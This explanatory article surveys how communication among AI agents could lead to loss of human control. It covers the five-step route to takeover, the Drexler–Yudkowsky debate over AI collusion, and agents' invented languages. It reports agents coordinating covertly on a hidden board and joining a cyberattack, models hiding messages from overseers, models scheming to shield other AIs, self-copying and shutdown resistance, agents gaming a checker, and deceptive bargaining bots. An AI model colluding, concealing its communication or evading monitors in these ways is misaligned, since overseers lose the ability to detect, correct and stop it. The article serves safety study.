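# Communication among AI agents and the loss of human control

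## How messages between AI agents could lead to a loss of control

Communication among AI agents is the exchange of messages, files or other signals between AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Most of it is routine, such as one agent asking another to look up a figure or test code through tools a company set up for this purpose. But agents have also exchanged messages without authorisation, most notably in the summer of 2026, when agents at the AI company OpenAI organised themselves on a hidden message board. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the episode for general readers.

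Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems increasingly interact in use. A group of systems that share information may be able to do things that no member could do alone, and tests of single systems would not reveal these abilities. Several more steps would be needed for such a group to gain power over people.

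### Agents, instances and channels

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task, choosing its own actions over many steps. The tools might be a web browser, an email account or a command line for running programs. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), an article by the UN's news service in Global Issues, contrasts agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, with chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions. For example, a chatbot asked about trains to Leeds writes an answer, while an agent can compare the fares, buy the ticket and enter the journey in a calendar.

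Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, costs almost nothing. A developer can therefore spread the cost of training over millions of instances, or running copies, of the model, as Hammond and colleagues observe. Instances of one model have the same weights and so the same dispositions, though each has its own task and its own record of what it has done so far.

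Companies run many instances at once partly because some jobs divide naturally. Hammond and colleagues mention tasks whose parts must be done separately and at the same time, tasks too complex for one agent to direct, and tasks where the owner wants a spare in case one agent fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped guide, gives the example of a literature search. A lead agent splits the user's question into topics and hands each to a subagent, and the subagents work in parallel. Developers also run many copies side by side when they train and test a model. They usually want each of these copies to work alone, because help from the others would spoil the measurement.

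The simplest way for agents to exchange messages is through a collaboration tool that their owner provides. Companies have published common formats for this, including Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for messages between agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data. Agents can also communicate less visibly through shared files. If an agent saves a note in a shared folder, any agent that later opens the folder can read it, even one that starts work a week after the first has stopped. Agents with different owners can communicate in the same way through any public web page that one can edit and another can read.

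An unsanctioned channel is a means of communication that the people running the agents neither provided nor allowed. It may use the same technology as an approved tool, which is one reason such channels are hard to rule out in advance. For example, a folder for storing software becomes an unsanctioned channel when agents that should be working separately start leaving notes in it.

### Control lapse, loss of control and takeover

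Oversight is people's ability to see, understand and stop what AI systems do. A control lapse happens when oversight fails briefly and agents act outside their limits until people stop them. A lapse may do serious damage, but people are still in charge afterwards.

Loss of control is a much stronger term. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described systems with "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording separates extremely costly recovery from impossible recovery, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such events, bases its whole scheme on that distinction. A response can still restore human control in the first case,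 but in the second the outcome is permanent. That outcome need not be extinction; the possibilities in the paper range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

Official bodies also use looser definitions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, describes situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Because of the word "reliably", people who shut a system down but could not have counted on doing so might qualify as having lost control under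 these definitions, while the stricter definition counts this as a control lapse. Two people may therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened only because their definitions differ on this point. The stricter definition is more useful for asking whether agents could keep what they gain.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine oversight, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. Passive loss of control, in Bengio and colleagues' account, occurs when society adopts AI so widely that it relies too heavily on it for decisions and other important functions, even if no system resists control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in AI systems' decisions as two reasons why people might hand over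 so much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both forms as loss of control, whether they involve one system or many and whether they are accidental or intentional, including when someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system.

In a takeover, the most extreme form of active loss of control, AI systems gain power over people and hold it against resistance. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* concentrates on systems that seek power because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. Unlike an ordinary fault, a system that resists can move, hide or strike back while engineers look for the problem.

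### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents can also do harm without any of them seeking power. Coordination risk refers to harm that arises from how agents interact, whatever their goals. In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort such failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, which call for pulling to the right to let an ambulance pass, and the other on Indian rules, which they set up as pulling to the left. They then gave both copies road scenes with an emergency vehicle. The specially trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special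 training. Both copies had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each followed a sensible rule for doing so. The models are old and the set-up is artificial, but the mechanism does not depend on either, since two conventions can each work well and still be incompatible.

Conflict is a failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. Examples include wars and the emptying of a sea by a group of fishing fleets. Conflict can occur even if every agent is faithful to its owner, because the owners may want incompatible things.

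Agents collude when they cooperate against someone else's interests. The classic example is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they arrive at the same conduct without communicating. Hammond and colleagues suspect that this distinction will become less clear for AI agents, whose communication can take forms very unlike human speech. They also count it as collusion when agents that are not rivals share an aim that people would not want, a case that older definitions leave out.

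Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same improvement for conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' goals are themselves at odds with what people want, and greater ability may make the result worse.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* explains seven risk factors behind the failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another, problems with trust and commitment, security weaknesses specific to groups, and emergent agency. Emergent agency means that a group of agents has goals or capabilities that no member has, and it is the factor closest to the fear of a takeover.

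### The five-step argument

The route from messages to a takeover has five steps:

1. Contact: agents can reach one another.
2. Common aim: they act on an aim that their overseers did not set.
3. Joint capability: together they do what none of them could do alone.
4. Failure of oversight: people do not notice, or notice and cannot stop them.
5. Lasting power: the agents gain power that outlasts attempts to remove it.

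A hypothetical accounting firm shows how far the first four can go. The firm runs twelve instances of one model overnight, each preparing a different client's books in its own folder. A program checks the results, and the firm rates the agents by how many files pass. All twelve can also write to a shared folder of letter templates. One night an agent leaves a note there saying that files with very long attachments seem to pass without being read. Other agents find the note when they open the folder for a template, try different lengths and write down the results. Soon all of them are padding their attachments. Nobody at the firm told the agents to get files past the checker whether or not the figures were right, and no single agent, with one file a night, could have worked out the checker's blind spot so quickly. The manager is pleased with the pass rate for two weeks, until a client complains.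 The manager then reads the templates folder, stops the jobs and restores the old files by lunchtime.

That is a control lapse. The first four steps have all happened, but the firm has as much control over its computers as before. It would be a takeover if the agents had copied themselves to servers the firm could not find, held the keys to its bank accounts and customers' records, and could use them to keep people from taking anything back. Researchers worry about this happening to a country or the world. A few copies that survived on unknown servers, with no power over anyone, could amount to a loss of control if they were hard enough to remove, but they would not yet be a takeover.

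Because every step has to hold, the probability of a takeover by this route is the probability of contact, times the probability of a common aim given contact, and so on down the list. To use made-up numbers, if contact were certain and each of the next three steps followed 90% of the time, all four would hold about 73% of the time. If lasting power then followed in 1% of those cases, the probability of a takeover would be less than 1%. So even with strong evidence for the early steps, the overall probability can depend mostly on the last one. The steps are not independent, though. An agent skilled enough to find a hidden channel is probably also better than most at evading a monitor, so a discovery about one step should shift the estimates for others.

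Evidence of contact between agents is the easiest to get. Investigators can look for text that one agent wrote in the material another agent read, and then for a change in what the reader did. If isolation held while capable agents tried to get around it, that would be evidence against contact. Similar behaviour alone proves little, since instances with the same weights may act alike without communicating. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents' decisions can be correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and they describe how an agent might cooperate with a near-copy of itself simply because it expects the copy to choose as it does. The useful test is to cut the channel and see whether the joint behaviour stops. If it continues, closing channels will not be enough to prevent it.

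A common aim is harder to establish. Agents can have one without being conscious, as long as their actions keep converging on the same result and adjust when something blocks the way. Bengio and colleagues explain how a model can pick up an aim nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to reach the place instead of the coin, and a thousand instances of that agent would have learned the same thing. Agents with shared weights may therefore start with a common aim without needing to negotiate one, and messages would only help them pursue it.

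Agents working towards the same forbidden result after clear instructions against it would count as evidence here, especially if some gave up their own scores to help the rest. A human instruction that explained the behaviour would count against it, as would a finding that each agent was doing its own assigned task and found the others' notes useful. The aim also matters. The accounting agents wanted files to pass, which is very different from wanting power. But an agent that has been switched off can't get any files to pass, and Bengio and colleagues list resistance to shutdown among the things a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with people's intentions) might do to keep pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is. How often modest aims lead to such resistance has to be determined by observation.

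Testing for joint capability means comparing a group of agents with a single agent that has the same tools and the same total computing time. If the group succeeds where the single agent fails, the group adds something. If the single agent does as well when given longer, the messages did little more than save time. Hammond and colleagues raise the possibility that several agents could combine to get around safeguards that would stop each of them alone. But groups also have weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a system with a lead agent and subagents, one agent's mistake can spread to the others, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way at once.

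The facts that matter for oversight are how long the agents went unnoticed, who noticed them, and whether the first attempt to stop them worked. If a monitor raises the alarm within minutes and a clean shutdown follows, that is evidence against this step. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. Some experimental evidence suggests that agents could hide their messages in plain sight. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 slipped hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. The researchers had asked it to do this, so the study tested whether models can conceal messages but not whether they would choose to.

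It also matters why oversight failed. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the UN panel treated the 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. It argues that the breach was a failure of corporate oversight, for which established forms of liability exist. The panel had granted that the immediate lesson was about neglected basic security, but it was more concerned that current training can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. Both accounts can be true of the same event, one about the fourth step and the other about the second, but they lead to different forecasts. Ordinary diligence will repair oversight that failed because nobody looked, but it may not be enough if agents hid from people who were looking, especially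 since more capable agents will be better at hiding.

The evidence is weakest for lasting power. Stronger evidence would be agents that keep running after the computers' owners try to shut them down, or that hold money, servers or authority that people cannot withdraw. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found persistence only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. But models still could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing a cloud computing company's identity checks. By August, there were more tests of self-copying and resistance to shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats these tests as evidence about separate components of a full loss of control, not as a demonstration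 that current systems could cause one.

People successfully stopped the OpenAI agents, which counts against this step. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, correctly notes that this does not demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable agents. The episode also does not demonstrate that people will lose control of them.

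### Losing control when no agent has an aim of its own

The five steps describe an active route to losing control, but people can also lose control without the second step, when every agent does exactly what its owner asked.

Suppose the accounting firm's templates folder contained no notes, the agents were honest and the books were correct. Over a few years, the firm lets the agents answer clients, set fees, order supplies and settle disputes with other firms' agents. The staff who knew how to do this work leave, and nobody replaces them. When the manager later dislikes how the firm treats its smaller clients, she finds that she cannot change it, even though no agent has hidden anything or resisted her. The fees depend on agreements among hundreds of agents elsewhere, nobody at the firm can follow the correspondence, and switching the agents off would close the business. If the same thing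 happened to most firms, ministries and banks, nobody would steer the resulting economy of AI systems, and regaining control could become extremely costly for everyone. That would meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control by the passive route.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control in terms of what people can no longer do. AI systems can flood the places where people make decisions, such as courts with fake evidence or research journals with fake submissions. Human control then declines without any AI gaining it. Messages between agents can have the same effect through volume alone. As agents settle more matters among themselves, people can read fewer of the messages and correct fewer of the decisions, even if every channel is approved and every message is open to inspection.

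Investigators at such a firm would have to check whether the staff could still explain the agents' decisions, overrule a decision, and run the business for a month without the agents. They would find nothing wrong if they looked only for hidden channels and forbidden aims.

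## Drexler's proposal that AIs could check one another, and the objection that they would collude

When agents exchange more messages than people can read, other AI systems could read the messages instead. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether this would help. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can get trustworthy results from AI systems they do not trust by having the systems check one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks sufficiently capable systems would make agreements with one another that exclude people. Both were writing about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every task. But their arguments bear on any group of agents, because they concern whether agents will come to share an aim that people did not set, and whether any of them would report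 the others.

### Why many systems need not act as one

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to an assumption he often met in informal discussions, that a group of highly capable agents will behave like one big agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as though it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and tried to maximize its expected utility. Drexler is willing to describe a single AI system this way, but the theorem does not extend to groups. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and in game theory rational agents often end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. People can also take a question to one member of a group and then to its competitor, which they could not do if the group were a single agent.

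Drexler claims that designers have a choice, not that groups of AI systems are always safe. He expects perverse interactions among AI systems to be routine, and he treats the accidental emergence of dangerous agents as a real concern. He considers a set of question-answering systems, some of which might give deceptive answers to further their own aims, and lists the conditions that would make it easier or harder for them to deceive people together.

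| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one defects | The others can carry on | The scheme fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions everyone can see | One-off, with most actions hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Patchy |
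| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels |

Drexler's 2019 list has no row on communication, but his later versions do, including the one in his 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

Drexler points out that good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Anyone who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems for proposals and set others to look for faults, and a single critic can expose a deception. Developers can also run a fixed copy of a system that remembers nothing from one question to the next. Such a copy cannot negotiate or find out whether a partner kept its side of a bargain. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes a division of labour based on these practices. Competing models propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan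 in small steps while separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

The accounting firm's twelve agents were copies of one model and shared a folder, so they had almost none of this protection. Many real groups of agents are more like them than like Drexler's design. Collusion in such a group confirms the left-hand column of his table but does not test his proposal.

### Yudkowsky's objection

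Yudkowsky addressed such plans in a 2022 list of reasons he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thought they would naturally cooperate with one another and not with people, because their agreements would depend on reasoning about each other's code, which people cannot do reliably.

He gave an example of how two such systems could trust each other. One AI designs molecular machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. To get a harmful design approved, the designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that passes the design. It does not have to know what the checker wants, since half a universe is useful for almost any purpose. The checker examines the designer closely enough to be sure that the commitment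 is binding, and passes the design. A human checker could not accept the offer, because it could not tell a binding commitment from a lie. In a second version, the design contains the program for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs, and only a very capable checker would recognise the program.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes other ways AIs might come to trust each other. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI to represent them both. People invited to join such a project could not tell whether a design would cheat them.

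When Drexler republished his argument in 2022, he and Yudkowsky debated it directly. Yudkowsky thought it hubris to suppose that people could arrange for twenty much smarter entities to betray one another when all twenty would do better by cooperating. Drexler answered that he only had to show that some arrangements resist collusion, while anyone dismissing the whole approach had to show that every arrangement fails. His logic is correct, but a company cannot use it to determine whether the arrangement it can afford to build would resist collusion.

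Yudkowsky also conceded that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he asked what those systems could do to prevent disaster before someone built stronger ones. Drexler would use them for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so that strong defences were in place first. Their disagreement is therefore partly about timing and how much useful work people can get from AI before it can make the agreements that Yudkowsky describes.

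### Agreement without messages

Inspecting another system's mind requires access to it, and a developer can refuse that access. But Yudkowsky's argument also covers systems that only reason about what the others' code is likely to be, and these systems might not need to exchange anything.

In the simplest case, two copies of the same model can each report the other for cheating. Suppose each gains 5 if both stay silent. If only one reports, it gets a reward of 6 and the other gets nothing. If both report, each gets 1. An agent that takes the other's choice as fixed will report, because 6 is better than 5 and 1 is better than nothing. Two such agents will both report, and each will get 1.

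Suppose an agent believes the other will make the same choice with probability p. Silence is then worth 5p on average and reporting is worth p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 5p, so silence is better if p is above 60%. Exact copies in the same situation could estimate p at close to 100%, so both would stay silent without communicating.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning, since an agent's choice does not cause its copy to do anything. Yudkowsky favours logical decision theory, a family of theories on which the reasoning is good. Whether AI systems would collude depends on how they reason, whether or not that reasoning is correct.

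*A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* explains how the idea might extend to systems that are not copies. Because all reasoners face the same reality, their methods should become more similar as they improve, and each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking. The essay compares them to criminal suspects questioned separately. Two who know each other well may guess the same alibi, while a third whom they barely know tells a story that does not fit, even if the two bear the third no ill will. People would be in the third suspect's position, unable to predict the AIs and hard for the AIs to predict.

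If AIs can agree in this way, cutting every channel between them will not prevent it, and investigators will find no incriminating messages. But it is doubtful that similar reasoning leads to identical choices. Two excellent chess players make different moves in different positions, and a system that proposes plans is in a different position from one rewarded for finding fault with them.

In his 2019 report, Drexler considered a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer that others like themselves exist and reason their way into a conspiracy. He replied that systems this capable would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including judges and competitors, and would see that conspiring was risky. In the example above, differences between the agents lower p, and larger rewards for informers raise the level p must exceed for silence to be the better choice. If the reward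 for reporting alone is 20 instead of 6, that level rises to about 83%.

A modest form of agreement without messages already occurs. *More than Independent* (2026) describes a game in which copies of a language model had a shared wiki and an explicit rule against sharing. Copies broke the rule, and did so at a higher rate when there were more of them. They found one another's pages because they tended to use the wording of the question as the title. The wording served as a Schelling point, a choice that several parties settle on separately because it stands out. The copies settled only on where to find information without messages, and they still needed the wiki to pass it on. The result comes from a single controlled game, so it does not show how often this would happen in real workplaces.

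### The chance that nobody reports

Drexler's case for large numbers of agents can be written as a formula. If each of n agents independently reports wrongdoing with probability r, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − r)ⁿ.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 700 OpenAI agents that joined a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so 700 is a realistic n. If r is 1%, a made-up figure, the chance that none of the 700 reports is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. With the same r, 69 agents would give an even chance of a report, and about 300 would give a 95% chance.

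All of this depends on the word "independently". Whatever makes one instance of a model keep quiet may do the same to the rest. Let c be the probability that a shared disposition silences all of them at once. The chance that nobody reports becomes

c + (1 − c)(1 − r)ⁿ.

If c is 50%, the chance of total silence is about 50% for 700 agents and still about 50% for 7 million. Even a c of 1% raises the chance for 700 agents from 0.09% to about 1.1%, twelve times as high. Once there are a few hundred agents, adding more copies hardly lowers the chance of total silence.

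Using different models can help. Suppose the 700 agents consist of 100 instances each of seven unrelated models, and each model has its own 50% chance of a disposition that silences all its instances. The chance that one model's instances all stay silent is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 68%. The chance that all seven groups stay silent is 0.68⁷, or about 7%. *More than Independent* likewise suggests mixing model families as a defence. But unrelated models are hard to find, because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods. Models from different companies may therefore keep quiet for the same reasons.

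In the 2022 discussion, Drexler accepted that copies need special care and said that designers must sometimes count several copies as a single source of information. He also suggested some measures that could work even on copies. Designers could deny them a shared clock, which makes it harder for them to act at the same moment, and auditors could rerun a copy from a saved state many times under different conditions to see whether it ever reveals that it is colluding.

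The formula also leaves out what happens after an agent reports a scheme. The report stops the scheme only if someone reads and believes it, and if a single informer is enough to ruin the scheme. False alarms make reports harder to believe. If each agent wrongly accused the others in one run out of a thousand, 700 agents would produce at least one false accusation in about half of all runs, and the people receiving them might soon stop paying attention.

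Drexler and Yudkowsky can agree on this arithmetic but disagree about how large c is and whether it stays small as systems become more capable. Drexler expects designers to keep it low by using different systems with opposed tasks. Yudkowsky expects capable systems to find reasons to stay silent that apply to all of them despite their differences.

### What experiments suggest about silence

*Colosseum* (2026) tested 19 models by giving pairs of agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. With 11 of the models, the pair gained some advantage over the rest of the group, but about half of the models would have shown a gain by chance even if the channel had made no difference. When the agents were told to collude, 15 of the 19 models showed an advantage, and AI judges also detected collusion in 15. When the agents were not told to collude, the judges detected it in only 2 models,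 compared with the 11 that showed an advantage. *Colosseum* interprets this gap as hidden collusion, but some of the 11 may not have been colluding.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports more direct evidence that a model may protect another from people. Researchers had models write out their reasoning on a scratch pad, told them that nobody would monitor it, and found them making plans to help other AIs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, weighed the trade-offs of reporting accurately. A monitor with this disposition would have a lower r than its designers assumed, and if all the monitors shared it, c would be higher too.

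Training may be one cause. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don’t like*, an essay written after the July attack, notes that companies train agents to coordinate on coding projects too large for any one of them. Collusion requires the same skills and habits, and an agent may not easily tell when people want it to cooperate and when they do not. A monitor cooperates with people if it reports an agent, but it also cooperates with the agent if it says nothing. The essay recommends measuring agents' ability to collude separately from their inclination to do so. This would help settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about ability, while the experiments so far are mostly about inclination.

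### Whether AIs with different aims would side against people

Two AIs with different aims have no obvious reason to be loyal to each other. In the 2022 debate, one critic argued that they would be rivals for the same resources and that any alliance would last only until one could overpower the other. People would be potential allies too, and a few AIs that cared about people even imperfectly might form the core of a coalition that included them.

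Yudkowsky replied that different aims are rarely exactly opposed. A defender of his view gave the example of two AIs that people might switch off. Both AIs would rather get rid of people and toss a coin to decide which of them gets the universe than risk ending up with nothing. They would have a reason to make this deal unless each one's gain were exactly the other's loss.

That comparison leaves out a third option, informing on the other AI for a reward. Suppose a plot has a 1% chance of success and would give each of two plotters half of everything. Joining is then worth 0.5% of everything on average, before counting the penalty for failure, and people could offer more than that if the AI trusted them to pay. If the plot were 90% likely to succeed, they would have to offer almost half of everything. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the same website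 as the earlier essay on the rule of law, compares people to children who govern a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest. The payments work until the sociopaths can take the chest. Rewards for informing are therefore most useful while AI systems are still weak enough to need what people can offer.

AIs may not need to agree perfectly to ally against people. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* describes two colonial powers that hate each other, and a tribe that tries to play one against the other. The powers' envoys meet often and understand each other's hints, while the tribe meets with them only occasionally. Each power uses the tribe's offer to bargain with its rival, and they eventually divide the territory between them. This story requires no unusual theory of rational choice, but it does depend on the powers talking freely. Drexler's limits on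 communication would therefore work better against this kind of collusion than against silent agreement among copies.

Other writers doubt that even copies would easily act together. In a discussion titled *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, participants consider billions of digital copies of John von Neumann, working on servers around the world, who come to think they should be in charge. One participant denies that the copies would decide anything collectively, because cooperating with a near-copy of oneself is not trivial. The copies would have different jobs and information, and each would have to guess which others were ready to act. Another participant thinks AIs might not need to coordinate much to take over. Some critics of Yudkowsky expect AIs' ability to coordinate to improve gradually, so that people hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating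 than people are. If so, people will have to deal with imperfect AI alliances long before flawless ones.

Even if AIs kept one another in check, they might not protect people. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, expresses the hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) replies that such AIs might treat one another fairly but act like an unchecked government towards people. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* makes a similar point about property. People don't expect a farmer who takes eggs from a hen to steal from his neighbours, and AIs might likewise respect one another's property while taking what belongs to people.

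## AI agents that develop language people cannot read

A monitor, whether a person or an AI system, can report a scheme only if it understands what the agents are writing. Some journalists go further and treat control as lost once people can no longer read the messages. Geekweek, for example, published a Polish story about agents with their own dialects under the headline *Maszyny zaczęły mówić własnym szyfrem. Ludzie tracą kontrolę nad AI* ("Machines have started speaking their own cipher. People are losing control of AI"). Similar stories date back to at least 2017, when journalists wrote about a pair of bots at Facebook.

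### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) taught bots to bargain. Two bots saw the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and had to divide them. Each bot had its own secret values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole pool. Each bot scored the total value of the items it got, or nothing if the two failed to agree.

The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that score well. When both bots learned this way, their language drifted away from English, so the researchers stopped training one bot after the imitation stage and trained only the other against it. They also trained the learning bot to imitate human conversation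 again after every four reinforcement learning updates.

The learning bot then beat the frozen one by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2. Few of the people paired with the bots seemed to realise they were talking to a machine.

In the summer of 2017, news outlets around the world printed a garbled exchange between two of the bots and reported that Facebook had shut them down in alarm because they had invented their own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The paper had come out weeks before most of those headlines, and it describes the frozen partner as an ordinary training decision. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so the bots had to keep using English that people could understand.

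The paper also contains a more troubling result, which the shutdown story missed. Some bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession, though nobody had designed them to do this. They misled the other side in English that anyone could read.

### Why the English drifted

During practice, the training made a bot's words more likely if the deal scored above the running average and less likely if it scored below. The size of the adjustment depended on r − μ, where r is the bot's score and μ is the average, with somewhat more weight on words near the end of the conversation. Nothing in that formula refers to English. If "ball" came to mean "hat" for both bots, they could strike the same deals and score the same points. The same is true of any change of vocabulary that both bots adopt, so the score does not favor the English they started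 with over another code that works equally well.

The researchers' two remedies made training favor English. A frozen partner that knows only English responds badly to anything else, so drifting lowers the score. The lessons in human conversation directly move the wording back toward English. They work roughly like training on r + λh, where h measures how closely a message resembles what a person would write and λ is the weight designers give it. If λ is zero and both partners are learning, nothing keeps the language human.

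Agents that start with no human language can develop very private codes. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents learned to forage together by exchanging symbols whose meanings they had to work out through practice. After training, they succeeded more than 95% of the time in every foraging game. But an agent failed when the researchers paired it with a copy of itself, because it understood only its training partner's language, not the one it produced.

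Today's agents already know English, and their weights normally stay fixed while they work, but they can still develop shorthand from earlier messages. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes a game designed to provoke this. One agent can see the symptoms of a sick, cube-shaped alien but knows nothing about its anatomy, while a doctor on the phone knows the anatomy but cannot see the alien. The alien gets worse the longer they talk, so agents that play repeatedly have good reason to stop using full sentences. In another of the project's games, which involves spotting differences, agents under pressure developed their own language.

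Sometimes people design the shortcut themselves. In 2025, a video went viral in which two voice assistants, on a call about a hotel booking, discover that both are AI and switch from English to bleeps. According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, two developers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, built the system, called Gibberlink, at a hackathon in London. They had told both agents to switch if the other seemed to be an AI. The bleeps came from ggwave, an open-source program by Georgi Gerganov that sends data as sound, much as dial-up modems did in the 1980s. The devices showed parts of the conversation as text, and anyone could decode the rest by playing the video to ggwave's public web page.

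### Emergence AI's simulated worlds

The New York company Emergence AI published simulations in September 2026 in which agents changed how they spoke without being told to. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) had introduced the company's platform that May to study behaviour that appears only when agents interact for weeks. The agents share a simulated town, remember what has happened and vote on how to run the town.

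For the second round, *Emergence World 2*, the company created eight worlds with ten agents each and planned to run them for 16 days. In each of seven worlds, a single model powered all ten agents, and the eighth world used a mixture of models. Every world had the same rules, more than 34 locations, New York's weather, access to real news and more than 120 tools. Fernández de Lis (2026) reports how many of the agents' messages the researchers could not understand in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*.

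| Model | Messages the researchers could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | Nearly 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Up to 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Under 5% for almost the whole run |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% for almost the whole run |
| Grok 4.3 | World collapsed on day four |

The researchers worked out some of the slang. In the GPT world, agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean that someone had checked for a signal and found none. Claude agents wrote "name-first" 1,065 times, for taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. In the mixed world, a "cold read" was an independent check to settle a dispute. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) explains a stranger example from a Claude agent, "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time."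 A "cold hand" was an independent reviewer, so the sentence apparently describes a document that improved over three reviews. But nobody has explained a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted", though the agents regularly used "demurrage" for a tax on idle wealth.

The most popular phrase, "the ledger remembers", meant that others would hold an agent's past behaviour against it. Agents used it about 5,000 times, and it came from the Mistral world, where the researchers could understand more than 95% of messages. People can evidently still understand a group that uses a lot of slang, so the number of new phrases is a poor measure of how much they have stopped understanding.

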